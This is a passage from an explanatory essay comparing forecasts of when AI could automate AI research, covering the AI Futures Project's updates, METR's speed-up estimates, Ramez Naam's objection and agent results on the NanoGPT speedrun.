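In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this weakness in August and switched to a method they preferred. They estimate the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract 1, and work out how long the result takes to double. For example, if programmers now work at twice their old speed and the result doubles every six months, they will work at 3 times their old speed after six months, 5 times after a year and 9 times after 18 months. The method still needs a reliable figure for today's speed-up, and estimates in the surveys above range from 1.4 to 12.

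*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

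That large change depends heavily on the METR report. The group combined METR's doubled pace with its guess that 80% of the increase was due to AI. This gave an AI speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. If AI's share is much lower, most of that lead disappears. On other measures, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, using data up to July 2026.

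Others use different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable:

| Who, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, May 2026 | An AI able to build its own successor without human help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
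| OpenAI, in 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 |
| Experts in a METR survey, August 2025 | Effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) growing three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 8% |
| Ramez Naam, September 2026 | A self-sustaining loop | No date; the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger |

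OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company that is raising money has reasons to announce ambitious ones. Clark's milestone asks whether an AI could build a successor at all, so it could come earlier than a superhuman researcher. An AI might manage the job slowly, or at a higher cost than people would. The survey is more than a year old, and its respondents had none of the evidence from 2026. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds.)

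Even people who share the AI Futures Project's worries disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If no one tries to slow down, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Naam's objection

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They had an 80% success rate at a task length of about 15 minutes, which had not clearly increased by July. On METR's coding benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate at about three hours. Naam accepts that the tasks differ, but thinks a gap this large should make people wary of forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. His later essay, *The Most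 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

This is good evidence against a fully automated loop in the near future, but weaker evidence against faster progress, because a model that needs help after 15 minutes can still save a researcher hours. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to this kind of assistance. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also wrote his first essay before METR's report, and one of his arguments was that progress showed no sign of speeding up.

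Naam estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger, a much larger gap than Cunningham and colleagues' 9% against 15%. But METR's lower survey figure gives a sevenfold gap, which is within Naam's range. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from different beliefs about how much AI helps researchers today.

Noahpinion also describes a model estimated by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. His comparison is more convincing for the parts of AI research that have a quick, reliable test.

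### Where evolutionary search comes in

The forecasts of Clark and the AI Futures Project, like OpenAI's target, concern AI that does AI research, but the AI Futures Project lists time horizons, speed-ups and revenue as its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite no study of AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine or any similar system.

The closest thing to such evidence is a METR test of how much agents can improve a program if they spend more. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to beat the March 2026 record.

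The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding more. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and the program was already highly optimised, so there might have been much more for them to find in a fresh problem.

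Experiments with evolving agents have shown a similar pattern. In the ELITE run, for example, the first accepted change brought most of the gain. A forecaster can't put these results directly into the equation, because they measure success at repairing software rather than growth in AI capability. A series of swap tests on real AI research that recorded the spending each time would come much closer to measuring the middle factor in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If each new ECI point made the improver 15% more productive, the loop would be at their threshold.
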